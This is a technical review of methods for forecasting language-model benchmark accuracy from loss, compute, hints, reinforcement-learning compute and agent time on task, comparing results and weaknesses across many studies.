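A given error in the predicted loss changes the accuracy forecast by about six times as many points in the middle of the curve as near chance. Developers mostly want forecasts for tests that the next model will partly solve, so their forecasts tend to fall on the steep middle part.

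The forecast also depends on the loss floor E. As compute grows without limit, the loss approaches E, so the forecast accuracy levels off at the curve's value at E, which may be well below the logistic's own ceiling. In this example, forecasts can never exceed 82.6% if E is 0.8, or 73.4% if a poor fit puts E at 0.9. The second step adds its own error, because small models usually supply points only on the high-loss side of the curve, and the steepness of the rest has to be extrapolated.

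### Averages are easier to predict than single tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. For the second step they used an exponential curve:

error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the error rate stays near ε, and it falls faster and faster as the loss improves. This describes only the left-hand half of an S, since the curve has no ceiling to level off at. Because e^L is the perplexity, the formula also makes accuracy a power law in perplexity plus a constant. With ε and k set to one and γ set to the number of tokens in an answer, it turns into the exact-match formula.

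In the first step, the team used runs that took 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, and came within 0.7%. Combining the two steps, they then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 17 tests, from runs that used 20 times less compute. The relative error of the prediction was 0.05% when the model was trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb. The 0.05% figure must be partly luck, since the same method missed by 3.6% on the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

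Predictions for single tests were less accurate. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% in relative terms, depending on the training text. Averaging helps because scores above the forecast on some tests offset scores below it on others. The choice of tests also helped. From 46 tests, the team kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance, which removed most of the tests with a long flat stretch in their accuracy curves.

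Forecasting accuracy also took about 11 times as much compute as forecasting loss, nearly all of it for one extra model with 1.4 billion parameters. Without that model, the prediction error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

### A ladder of small models

In 2024 Meta used a two-step method to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* that Meta's forecast for this single test and the average scores predicted by Gadre's team both needed at least 5% of the target model's compute. They aimed to predict scores on eight separate tests with about 1%.

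The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The "ladder" consisted of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, which is 3.2% of the compute used to train the smaller target, 1.3% of that for the larger, and just under 1% of the two combined.

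For the first step, the team replaced general loss with a task loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They fitted Hoffmann's joint law to the task loss of the 16 finished models. For the second step, they fitted a logistic curve to about 1,400 checkpoints and an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which they added to keep the curve sensible where the ladder had no data.

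| Test | 7 billion: predicted | 7 billion: actual | 13 billion: predicted | 13 billion: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
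| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On the first four tests, the forecasts were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Both steps contributed to the error on ARC-Challenge. For the smaller target model, the first step overestimated the task loss by 7%. Even with the true loss, the second step would have predicted an accuracy of only about 57%, nearly 5 points too low, and the error in the loss lowered the forecast by almost 6 more. On CommonsenseQA, the first step's loss estimate was off by 12%, but this changed the forecast by less than 4 points because that part of the curve is flatter.

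Developers can partly foresee the size of the prediction error before training the large model. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each test's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tests, these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the smaller target. Using less compute for the ladder can make predictions much less accurate. When the ladder used 0.1% of the smaller target's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

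The choice of loss had large but inconsistent effects. Replacing task loss with loss on general web text cut the relative error for the smaller target from 17% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but raised it from 1.3% to 2.2% on MMLU. The team also tried a loss that included the wrong options. On some tests it tracked accuracy more closely, as expected, since a multiple-choice score depends on the relative probabilities of the options. But this loss was harder to extrapolate, and the error on MMLU rose to 18%.

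In all eight tests, the model rated the full text of each option. The more familiar format, in which it picks a letter, gives no signal until a model has several billion parameters, so a ladder this small could not have forecast those scores. The team left out two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models didn't improve steadily on them.

### Going directly from compute to accuracy

If errors grow along the chain, one remedy is to drop the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted

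−ln Q = A C^(−α)

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are constants for each test. Solving for Q gives exp(−A C^(−α)), which is the Gompertz curve, so two constants cover both the S shape and the power-law tail.

The law holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which is 20 in the main experiments. A second version replaces the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β to cover other ratios. Both versions assume a perfect score is possible, though the paper includes a variant with a lower maximum score for tests with faulty questions.

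The team ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and scored the models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted the direct law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out any that scored within 5 points of chance, and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over the twelve tests was 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for a broken power law with one break, which has more constants. The direct law's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

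The same data gave a comparison with two-step prediction:

| Method | Average error in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken power law | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% |
| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |

The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the two direct methods match the averages of only five multiple-choice tests. The direct method's advantage is therefore clear on those five tests, but less certain on tests that require written answers or code.

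These results also don't show that the direct law would have predicted the OLMo models' accuracy better than Bhagia's ladder did. The larger OLMo target used about 200 times the compute of the biggest ladder model, while the Apple study extrapolated the direct law by a factor of only 6.7. Bhagia and colleagues also tried merging their two steps into one formula with seven constants, which did worse than the two-step version on four of their eight tests. The direct law's gain in the Apple study may come less from skipping the loss prediction than from having only two constants to fit, which leaves fewer ways for a small error to change the extrapolation.

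OpenAI had used a similar law for GPT-4 in 2023. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, using a thousand times less compute, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly. The Apple team took the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms, which gives the hardest problems a lot of weight.

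A direct law depends on the training text even more visibly than a law for loss does. When the Apple team trained models only on C4, ordinary web text, the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. Eight of the tests still gave usable curves.

### Borrowing other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder of models of increasing size, but hundreds of trained models are free to download. However, different developers get very different results from the same compute, so when accuracy is plotted against compute for all of these models, the points don't fall on a single curve.

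In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured ability first and compute second. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

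Write S for a model's position on these three scales. The law then has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β·S + α

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, while β and α depend only on the task. Within one family, the two parts combine into a logistic curve in log compute. Models from every family can be used to estimate β and α, even if their developers never published their compute.

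Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and predicted the accuracy of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cut-off to a quarter of that compute because too many of the smaller models could already do the sums. With many more data points than in earlier studies, the jumps in accuracy became smooth S-curves. The law predicted where these curves would rise, even though the models it was fitted to mostly scored poorly. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse.

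They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well, which is stronger evidence than a holdout. There is less evidence for AI agents. The law predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models, but they held out only two models on one test and one on another.

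The law predicts one score from other scores. To forecast the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet, a developer must first estimate its S from smaller models in the same family, so the forecast again takes two steps. The method is most useful when the new test is much more expensive to run than the standard ones, or for judging whether a technique will still help larger models. For instance, according to the fitted curves, letting a model write out its reasoning gains more from scale than taking a vote among several answers.

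### The best score that a budget can buy

Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, and two models built on the same base can score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that 98% of further-trained models stay below at each amount of pretraining compute, instead of the average score. This upper boundary is an S-shaped function of log compute. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level.

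The study used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. At 10^24 operations, the estimated boundary was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (a mathematics test).

The team fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics boundary kept moving up. In a separate fit that used model size and release date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH over the whole period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. An estimate of the mathematics accuracy achievable on a given budget may therefore be out of date within months.

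Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only at compute levels that the earlier models had already covered, so they tested whether it was stable over time, not whether it extrapolated to larger models. The test is also fairly lenient, since a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The upper boundary rose consistently with compute, whereas base models' scores often fell from one model to a larger one, and this may be the more informative result. Compute seems to predict the performance developers can get from a base model better than it predicts the base model's own score.

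### How often scaling is irregular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) estimate that only 39% of tests scale reliably. They reexamined the results of Gadre's team, this time looking at all 46 tests. On 18 of them, accuracy rose along a fairly clean curve as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, alternately rose and fell, scattered widely around a trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

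The share is a rough estimate. The researchers sorted the plots by eye, using informal descriptions, and acknowledge that others might classify some of them differently. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the trendless tests may have been too hard for every model in the study. They also classified curves that are flat, then steep, then flat again as irregular, although a logistic curve can describe these well once some models have reached the steep part. Tests on which accuracy falls as loss improves are a more serious problem, because no choice of S-curve would fix it.

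Their other results explain why two careful teams can disagree. The first cause is the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lay on the same curve for HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked much better at equal loss, because they were worse at code but not at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training text appeared better. This is expected, because the loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues shift with the training text.

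The second cause is the test set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that both Gadre's team and a project called DataDecide had used. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in the Gadre team's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two versions of the test differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues had to drop one test from the comparison because the software Gadre's team used contained wrong answer keys for it.

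Some irregularity therefore comes from the measurement, and better practice can reduce it. But a developer can't know in advance which tests will give predictable results. Bhagia's team and Gadre's team both reported their best results on tests they had first screened for a usable signal, so their methods are likely to produce larger errors on unscreened tests.

### Looking for signs of progress in the solution

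Every method so far needs small models that score above chance. In 2026 several teams tried to use models that don't. Patel and colleagues, for example, score how well a model predicts an expert's solution. They built 80 measures by combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with more weight on common tokens.

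They used the measures to forecast OLMo-3-7B's scores on ten tests at the end of a run of 1.4 million steps, using data from only the first 80,000 steps, an extrapolation of about 18 times. For each test, a selection procedure picked the measure that extrapolated best within the early data. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures gave the best forecasts on five of the ten tests. Their error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss, but on ARC-Easy it was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

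All these checkpoints come from one model of one size, so the experiment did not test forecasts for a larger model. The ten tests also did not include the hard reasoning problems that motivated the method. For those problems, the team extrapolated the measures but not the scores.

The measures are more convincing for comparisons, where only the order matters. DataDecide trained models of several sizes on each of 25 datasets. Applied to the smallest models, which used about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter targets, the best measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of datasets correctly. Ordinary test scores required roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

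### Letting a network learn the curve

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict benchmark accuracy instead of using a formula. Its inputs are the scores from the first part of a training run and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text. An average loss discards most of the detail in those probabilities, since two models with the same average may be good at quite different tokens. The network was trained on 144 DataDecide runs, each scored on 66 tests.

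Given the first 20% of an unfamiliar training run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. A logistic curve fitted to loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which removes any error from predicting loss. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

The comparison favours the network in one respect, because it is given the early scores of the run it is predicting and the logistic curve is not. This matters, since a version of the network given early scores but no loss predicted better on eight of ten well-known tests than a version also given the average loss. The full network beat both on all ten, so the individual token probabilities also help. As in the work of Patel and colleagues, the forecasts cover the rest of a run that has already started, here at most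 five times further. But Hu and colleagues did test the network on model families and sizes absent from its training data, up to 12 billion parameters, and its lead over the formulas was largest there.

### Partial hints

A third approach makes the test easier until small models can pass some of it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) controls the difficulty with a hint level H. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and H is the share revealed. In another, it sees the whole solution with a share 1 − H of the words blanked out. In a third, a stronger model that can see the solution influences the choice of every token, and H sets how strongly. When H is zero, each version is the original test.

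Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored close to zero without hints. Without them, the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K up to about 10^22 operations. When the researchers showed them solutions with half the words blanked out, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations up scored above 7%. The hint therefore had roughly the same effect as a thousandfold increase in compute.

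The forecast depends on this exchange rate being about the same at every level of accuracy. The law is

accuracy = lower + (upper − lower) σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), "lower" and "upper" are fitted limits, and a separate minimum keeps the curve flat where models have no measurable ability. A hint moves the S-curve to the left without changing its shape. Small models with large hints reveal the steepness β₁, and their scores at successively smaller hints reveal β₂, the distance that the curve moves back to the right as the help is withdrawn. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

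With the third kind of hint, a law fitted to Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations predicted the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions), hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

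A thousandfold extrapolation from models that score almost nothing is well beyond what the other methods have achieved. However, the standard curve was a weak baseline, because the paper concentrates on families in which some models score zero and others don't, where a curve without hints has the least information. The researchers also already had the large models' scores when they designed the method, so a forecast published before a training run would be a better test.

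The exchange rate is only approximately constant. For the two simpler kinds of hint, the joint law missed the measured accuracies by a little over 3 points on average, about twice the error of separate curves for each model and hint level. Following half of a solution is a different skill from finding one, and the law would fail if the two skills improved at different rates in larger models. The method also needs a worked solution for every question, which is easy to obtain for school mathematics but much harder for problems that take an expert days.

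Hints are also useful without extrapolation. They widen the gaps between models' scores while mostly keeping the models in the same order, so van Adrichem and colleagues could rank nearly identical models as accurately from one hinted attempt per problem as from five attempts without hints.

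## Do reinforcement learning and time spent on a task follow the same curves?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Because there is no fixed text to measure a loss on, researchers usually report the pass rate, the share of attempts that a checker accepts, which must lie between 0 and 1.

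Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted pass rates with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. This is the logistic curve in log compute, with the starting pass rate in place of chance level. C counts only the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours.

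Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. They held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run closely matched the rest. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to predict the pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

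These forecasts were easier than the number of hours suggests. The fit to the longest run has A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909, so the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most 3 percentage points. Extending the curve from 50,000 hours as a straight line in log compute, using its slope at that point, would have predicted a gain of at most 5 points.

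The steepness, B = 1.70, is about eleven times the exponent for loss in Hoffmann's law. At that steepness, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes only 13 times the compute. However, the steepness and the exponent are not directly comparable, because the steepness is based on compute counted only from the start of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. On a logarithmic axis of total compute, that whole run would cover less than a fiftieth of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

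### Which choices raise the ceiling

The standard recipe in this table has a batch size of 768 and allows about 14,000 tokens per answer:

| Setting | Ceiling, A | Steepness, B | Midpoint, M (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| About 32,000 tokens per answer | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
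| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling, but reaching the midpoint took more than four times as much compute. A developer who compared these settings in short runs would pick the wrong one, so Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing settings for their ceiling first and their speed second.

The loss function, which determines how rewards change the model's parameters, and numerical precision also had large effects on the ceiling. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and training is sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The method of rescaling rewards and the number of attempts per problem (with the total number of attempts fixed) made little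 difference to the ceiling.

The paper is inconsistent about how two training choices affect the ceiling. According to its abstract, the curriculum (which problems the model practises on, and when) and the off-policy method (how training uses answers from slightly outdated versions of the model) mainly affect speed. But in the experiments, the ceiling was higher when the model stopped practising problems it already solved at least 90% of the time, and according to an appendix, the off-policy method also changes the ceiling.

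A choice can also matter in one recipe and not in another. When the team reversed one choice at a time in the final recipe, every ceiling stayed within about 0.02, the margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. Even reversing the precision fix made little difference. The earlier comparisons are also less certain, because many of those runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The final recipe is only about two thirds of the way to its ceiling by then, and a ceiling is hard to estimate from that part of the curve.

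### Is the logistic better than a power law?

Khatri and colleagues give three reasons for using a logistic curve instead of the power law A − D/C^B. First, S-shaped curves have predicted other bounded scores well. Second, a power law fails at low compute, so using one means discarding early measurements, and even their longest fit had only about 75 points. Third, the logistic gave more stable ceilings. A power law fitted to the longest run from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. The logistic gave 0.645 both times.

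The third reason, which sounds the strongest, concerns only the start of the curve. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic has a power-law tail. With the constants of the longest run, the logistic has covered 85% of the gain at 30,000 hours and its power-law approximation 82%, and by 60,000 hours they agree to within half a percentage point. At 5,000 hours the logistic has covered 21%, while the approximation is far below zero. A power law gets flatter throughout, so fitting the early stretch, where the S is still getting steeper, requires a small exponent and a ceiling that is too high. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law only to hours 30,000 to 60,000, it gave the right ceiling.

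The logistic is therefore a practical way to use early measurements, but its stability is not evidence that the curve will level off where it predicts. A Gompertz curve also combines a slow start with a power-law tail, and the paper does not compare the two. The logistic fit also allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. This limit probably made little difference, since the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside that range, but it ruled out a ceiling of 1.0.

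In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the logistic with a straight line in log compute. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off, and the logistic predicted its average score better. Forecasts for individual coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

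Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, with an error that grows at most as the square of the range. A close fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence for either formula.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before the scores levelled off, so they fitted straight lines in log compute instead of estimating ceilings. The slope increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, and pretraining loss predicted the score a model would reach with a given amount of reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to one starting model therefore predicts another's scores poorly.

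The plateau can disappear under a different measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the average reward of single agents did not change smoothly with compute, but an Elo rating rose along a straight line in log compute. This allowed forecasts up to a hundred times further. In chess, a lead of d Elo points gives expected odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. If the study's rating works the same way, a straight line means that an agent's odds against a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute. Its expected score against that opponent then follows a logistic curve in log compute, with a ceiling of 100%.

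### Self-play and the ceilings it passed

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, fitted the same formula to a form of reinforcement learning in which a model also writes its own practice problems. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy wrote an easier, related one, and a third scored it for relevance and simplicity. Without that score, the second copy increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements that didn't help to prove the original theorems.

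The measure was the share of theorems proved at least once so far, plotted against the number of attempts. This share can never fall, and it covers the problems used in training, so it cannot be compared with a pass rate on held-out problems.

The fitted ceiling was 67.1%. It fell by 1.6% when the team removed the last 30% of the data, and it varied with a standard deviation of 1.1% when they repeatedly dropped a random half of the points. Both tests are mild, because the last 30% of the attempts covers only about a sixth of a tenfold step on a logarithmic axis, and dropping points at random hardly shortens the range. Bailey and colleagues use the fitted ceiling alongside long runs, not in place of them. For example, without the scoring copy, the fitted ceiling was 65.5%. That difference is not much larger than the uncertainty, but the full method was also ahead throughout training.

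Self-play passed the fitted ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method in fewer than 80 rounds. After 6.3 million attempts, the model had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters proved with four attempts at each. After 8 million attempts, self-play had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method had left unproved after 4 million. The lower ceiling was therefore a limit of the training method, not of the model or the theorems.

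The ranking of methods did not carry over between studies either. CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues chose for its high ceiling, came last of the three that Bailey's team tested for ordinary reinforcement learning. With CISPO, the model's answers soon became nearly identical across attempts, so it stopped finding new proofs.

Researchers have already exceeded some fitted ceilings by changing the recipe. This also happened within Khatri's study, where the standard recipe's ceiling was 0.610 but the longest run, which used a larger batch, reached at least 0.63 according to its own fit. It would be a more serious failure if an unchanged run passed its own fitted ceiling. Cheng's mathematics run comes closest to this. Its scores stayed nearer the straight line after the logistic had begun to flatten, which shows that the logistic forecast was too low, but not that the scores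 passed its ceiling.

### Hours spent on a task

An AI agent can also improve during a task without any change to its parameters, by trying things and using the feedback. *EdgeBench* measured this on 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Each of five models made three 12-hour attempts at every task. The models could test their work freely and submit it for official feedback. The average of the best scores so far followed a logistic curve in log time that starts from zero. The curves for single tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the fit improved as the ByteDance team averaged over more tasks. The same formula fitted smaller sets of 28-hour and 72-hour runs.

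Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for every model. But scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little change to predict.

Different S-curves fitted the data almost equally well, and a small calculation shows why this matters for estimating the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 49.8 after 8. The first five curves below pass exactly through those three scores, and the straight line is the best linear fit. The actual score at 12 hours was 51.3.

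| Curve | Forecast for 12 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Probit | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Gompertz | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Weibull | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Power law towards a ceiling | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| Straight line in log time | 53.4 | none |

The five curves with a ceiling differ by 0.4 points at 12 hours but by 4.6 points at the ceiling itself. The straight line is clearly wrong here, so the data do show that progress is slowing.

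The fit did not distinguish between the S-curves, so the team chose the logistic based on a theory that treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. For instance, a working program makes it possible to find bugs. If x is the share of the attainable score reached so far, the rate of progress is proportional to both x and what remains, 1 − x. Their product, x(1 − x), gives a logistic curve. Time enters as a logarithm because the theory assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of search required.

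One experiment supports the idea that agents build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, but 36.1 when the team took the best of six separate 2-hour runs. This counts against the Weibull curve, which the team associates with independent attempts. It does not favor the logistic over the Gompertz curve, in which progress also depends on earlier achievements. A poor Weibull fit would not rule out independent attempts either, because averaging over problems of varied difficulty changes their curve, as it does in repeated sampling.

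The theory also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. If they do not, the average curve can still be a smooth S, but its steepness partly reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. This is a real possibility because the curves for single tasks are very different, and the team lists it as a limitation.

The ByteDance team does not treat the fitted ceiling as a permanent limit either, because an agent may find new ways to make progress over a longer run. A better setup can also raise the whole curve. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher at 12 hours with a context window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000.

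## How far ahead can these curves forecast the strongest models?

A scaling law describes how a single training recipe performs as compute grows. Developers nearly always change the recipe between generations of models, and a new recipe can exceed the ceiling fitted to an old one. A chart of the best models by release date therefore covers a series of recipes, each with its own architecture, training data, post-training and compute budget. Progress on such a chart can speed up even when every recipe has diminishing returns.

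To see how, count an improvement in the recipe as if it were extra compute. If a new recipe needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss, it triples the "effective compute" of a run. Under the basic law, loss then falls over time at the rate

b × (L − E) × g

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Take b = 0.15, a reducible loss of 0.40 nats and tenfold growth each year. Loss falls by 0.12 nats in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. If effective compute then grows a thousandfold in the fourth year, loss falls by 0.09 nats, more than in the year before, although the law is the same.

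Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company would probably measure the contribution of better training recipes. In an invented example, the company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. Effective compute has grown tenfold, with the bigger run and the better recipe each contributing a factor of about three.

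The gain from a recipe can depend on the size of the run. Davidson supposes that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If the gain grows as a power of compute between those points, the power is about 0.11. The new recipe's exponent is then 0.167 instead of 0.15, an increase of 11%. A company that tested the recipe only in small runs would see almost none of the benefit.

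Estimates differ on how fast recipes improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three yearly gains: about 2.8 times (the compute needed halves every eight months), three times, and four times, which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the gain could be ten times a year or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Better data may account for most of the gain, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

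Marin's forecast for Delphi held over a 300-fold increase in compute. If the largest training runs grew threefold a year, they would take about five years to grow that much. Leading developers are unlikely to keep one recipe that long, so a scaling law will probably go out of date well before training runs reach the end of the range it can forecast.

### The loss curves published in late 2026

Laboratories had rarely published the losses of their strongest models. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a series going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes loss as a measure that developers could use for shared safety limits. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Yang (2026), in a report on the release for the Chinese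 news site DoNews, gives these approximate values:

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, with useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that people do not yet have tests for (a projection) |

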